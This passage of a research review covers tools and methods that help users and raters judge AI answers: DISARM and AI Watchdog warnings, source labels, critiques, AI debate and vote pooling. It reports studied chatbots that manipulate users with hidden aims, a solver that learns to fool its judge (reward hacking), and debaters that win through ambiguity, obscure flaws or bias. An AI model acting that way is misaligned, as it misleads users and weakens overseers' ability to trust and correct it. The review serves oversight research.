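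There is less evidence that showing sources helps. Readers have to check a source to learn anything from it, and checking takes effort. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. References may well work the same way. A link to the exact sentence could help, while a link to a 60-page report might only make the answer look more authoritative. Labels can fail too. In a shopping experiment the paper also cites, fewer than one in four people noticed that the AI was steering them towards sponsored products, and an explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect of the steering.

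Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has had mixed results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that, in one-off decisions, such prompts have reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations have. But three similar measures that force people to stop and think failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, all participants answered before they talked to the AI, and many still abandoned correct answers. The experiment had no group that skipped this step, so answering first may still have helped a little.

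Warnings about manipulative techniques do better on average, at least for material such as social media posts. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that advance warnings improved discernment without making people distrust everything. In five other studies, with 7,286 people, participants learned to recognise emotional manipulation but became no better at judging what was true unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. None of this research involved a chatbot that could change its approach from one message to the next.

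### Two tools that flag manipulation during a conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. Participants rated a statement on their topic from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging seven to ten messages with the chatbot.

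About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned that it could be manipulative. DISARM then labelled each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click to highlight the relevant phrase and read about the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve.

People without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position, while those with it moved 3.3. The DISARM group also rated the chatbot's advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.30) and trusted its intentions less (3.51, compared with 5.02). Even with the labels, about 40% of this group's messages went along with the chatbot, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives.

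DISARM clearly protected people from this chatbot, but because every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, it is unclear whether users learned to discount the manipulative replies or just stopped listening after the notice. The same notice might have made people ignore an honest chatbot. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot they knew was manipulative had changed their minds.

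Participants had good reason to lose trust in this chatbot. Their trust in AI assistants in general also fell in both groups, when the researchers measured it after revealing the hidden aim. One part of this general trust, the belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind, fell further among people who had used DISARM. This could be harmful if it leads them to reject good advice elsewhere.

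The labels were also more accurate than a real product's would be. The chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM took the label from that plan. Smith and colleagues had tried a classifier that used only the text, but its agreement with two human annotators was close to chance (kappa of 0.01 to 0.11). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

AI Watchdog used a working detector of dark patterns. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot's script called for ten dark patterns in 28 replies. In one reply, it warmly praised a hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than a nearby alternative. An animated dog sat beside the chat and barked when a language model detected a dark pattern.

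The researchers compared warnings during the conversation with a briefing beforehand. In one version of the warnings, participants also had to write a reply to each one, and in one version of the briefing, they had to write their own example of a dark pattern. In the table, "Followed the AI" means choosing the option the AI tried to steer participants towards.

| Group (30 people each) | Followed the AI | Dark patterns flagged by participants |
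|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced compliance. Its effect did not differ significantly from that of the warning that required a written reply, so it is too early to conclude that requiring a reply is counterproductive. No form of help significantly increased how many dark patterns people noticed, and 80% of participants flagged none. People can apparently resist steering without being able to identify it.

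The choice of hotel is the best evidence that people with help made better decisions. Half of the people without help chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings. In most of the other decisions, people only accepted or declined a suggestion, which could have been good even if it came with flattery. The compliance rate also covers only the decisions the chatbot tried to steer, so it doesn't show whether the warnings made people turn down good suggestions too.

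In the group with dismissible warnings, the detector missed about one of the ten scripted dark patterns and flagged about four of the 18 ordinary replies, so roughly a third of its warnings were false. The script is an imperfect standard, since human coders found the intended dark patterns in only 88% of the replies they checked. Most chatbots presumably manipulate less often than this one did. If 2% of a chatbot's replies contained a dark pattern and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 93% of the warnings would be false. Users would probably learn to ignore the warnings or become suspicious of good replies.

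### More time, pay and guidance for raters

A developer can ask more of paid raters than of users, but extra effort doesn't guarantee better judgments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

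Participants' final answers were right about 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. Doing research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's argument. That is plausible, but some questions may have misled people for the same reasons they misled GPT-4. A separate group of ten freelancers who never saw an AI answer were right 73% of the time. The best two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer made the others less accurate, but a larger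 trial would be worth running.

Half of the 106 participants also got a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not improve their accuracy, and slightly reduced it in the first wave of participants. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help.

In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues had half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers before they questioned the AI. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People who read both arguments did better when the AI was wrong and did not do noticeably worse when it was right. But they also moved less towards the AI's answer in general, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate. The arguments may have made people more sceptical of the AI without making them much better at spotting its errors.

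### Critiques

An AI critic points out possible flaws in an answer, and the rater decides whether they are real. This could save raters a lot of work, because confirming an error is often easier than finding it. Critics may also improve along with the models they criticise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models are better critics, although their answers are also harder to criticise.

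In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise its own solutions. A weaker language model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25, so the critic gained by exposing errors.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

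In early runs, however, the critic won almost every time because it wrote at length and the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although a short critique can't always explain a complicated mistake. People also tend to trust longer explanations, so critiques shown to human raters might need a limit too. The judge was an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much critiques would help people.

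### Debate and the results with human judges

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that can draw on more knowledge than they can. If one debater falsely claims that a long report contains some statistic, a rater working alone might have to read the whole report to catch the error. The other debater has a reason to point out that the statistic isn't there, and the judge then has only one claim to check. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute, so that models trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

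Accuracy is a fair test of judgment in these trials because a judge who has to choose between two answers can't do well by distrusting everything. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023), human debaters argued about a text that the judges couldn't read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

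In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had AIs debate before human judges. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the text nor a debate. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. This is encouraging because it suggests that persuasive skill can help people find the truth when the persuader faces an opponent.

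In both studies, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Newer trials have tested debate on topics people already have beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that debates about COVID-19 claims raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar science and technology. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The debate group started well below chance, so it had more room to improve. Each group also had fewer than 100 people, so luck could explain the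 difference in final accuracy. AI judges mostly gained little from debate, and some did worse.

The single adviser in these comparisons is also unusually bad, because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. A real chatbot chooses its own answer and is often right, so deferring to it works better. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which debate or a similar method had helped human judges more than a modern model that argued for its own answer. Debate may help mainly in the minority of cases where that model is wrong.

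### How debate can fail

A debater can win by using words ambiguously. For example, it might call a drug "safe" to mean that the drug rarely kills anyone, then use "safe" to mean "free of side effects" when that suits its argument better. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported this problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters, and proposed cross-examination as a remedy. The opponent questions a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which can't adjust its definitions to fit what came later. AISI notes that this is hard to test with people, since nobody can copy a human debater's earlier state of mind.

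Barnes and Christiano also found that a debater can win with a long argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Suppose a wrong conclusion rests on 100 plausible steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that some step must be wrong, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the error. Theorists have since proposed a version of debate that should avoid this problem under some conditions, but AISI lists testing it with people as future work.

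Style can also sway the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on early information. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself.

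Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, little better than chance on average. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side with the rewritten arguments. They sided with it less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%), but this wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate, because that side was right in half of the rewritten debates.

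The paper's title overstates these results. Liu and colleagues did not test a single adviser using the same techniques, who might have swayed people more. They also kept only rewritten debates that had shifted at least one AI judge's verdict, so typical jargon or padding may have less effect. More promisingly, people who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the others who gave explanations. Researchers could test whether focusing on such evidence improves accuracy by telling a random half of the judges to do so.

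None of the debaters in these human trials had trained against the judges they were trying to persuade. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael (2024) tested such training with AI judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win, but training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy. This supports the idea that an opponent changes what a model learns from being rewarded for persuasion, as the critic did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. However, the most effective alternative to debate was showing the judge separate arguments for both answers, so some of the benefit may come from presenting both sides rather than from the rebuttals.

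### Pooling and weighting judgments

Pooling raters' verdicts corrects only the errors they don't share. If seven raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 87% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

AI judges come close to this worst case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of about 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes from the same model. By a standard formula, *n* votes whose errors have a correlation of ρ carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes, so seven votes with a correlation of 0.7 carry as much as about 1.3 independent ones. Mixing different models did not make the errors independent.

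Developers can also give more weight to confident raters. One method weights each vote by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rater's stated probability of being right. A rater who is 90% sure gets a weight of 2.20 and outvotes two raters who are 60% sure, who get 0.41 each. This is the best rule if the raters' confidence is accurate and their errors are independent, but it will do harm if a polished wrong answer made the first rater so sure.

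Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts from people who had read the same debate. Individually, these people were right 61.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a simple group vote and 65.3% for a vote weighted by confidence, so voting added only about 1 to 4 points. The 57.6% accuracy of single judges in the main debate experiment is a less suitable baseline, because the pooled verdicts came partly from other participants. Letting people discuss the debate produced no measurable improvement.

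Confidence was still useful for deciding which verdicts to keep. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time but made up only 28% of the total. A developer who trained only on these would have cleaner data but much less of it, and it would probably include too few of the hardest questions. Confidence may also be a worse guide when raters have seen the model's answer, since Recchia and colleagues' freelancers became more confident in its wrong answers.

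### Why raters are easier to help

Developers can mix questions with known answers into a rater's work, tell the rater about mistakes, and give less weight to the ratings of people who do badly. This may help more than extra pay or time, because Jones and colleagues found that people stopped following a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers. The method works best if the known-answer questions contain the same kinds of errors as the real ones, since a rater who learns to catch invented quotations may still miss a subtle flaw in a proof.

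Most users get no such training or feedback, and few would read a six-part debate to decide whether to take a painkiller. But they know their own circumstances better than any rater does, and they can ask a pharmacist whether the drug is safe for them.

False alarms also affect the two groups differently. If a tool wrongly flags an answer during training, a developer can pay for a second opinion. A user who sees the same flag may ignore good medical advice.
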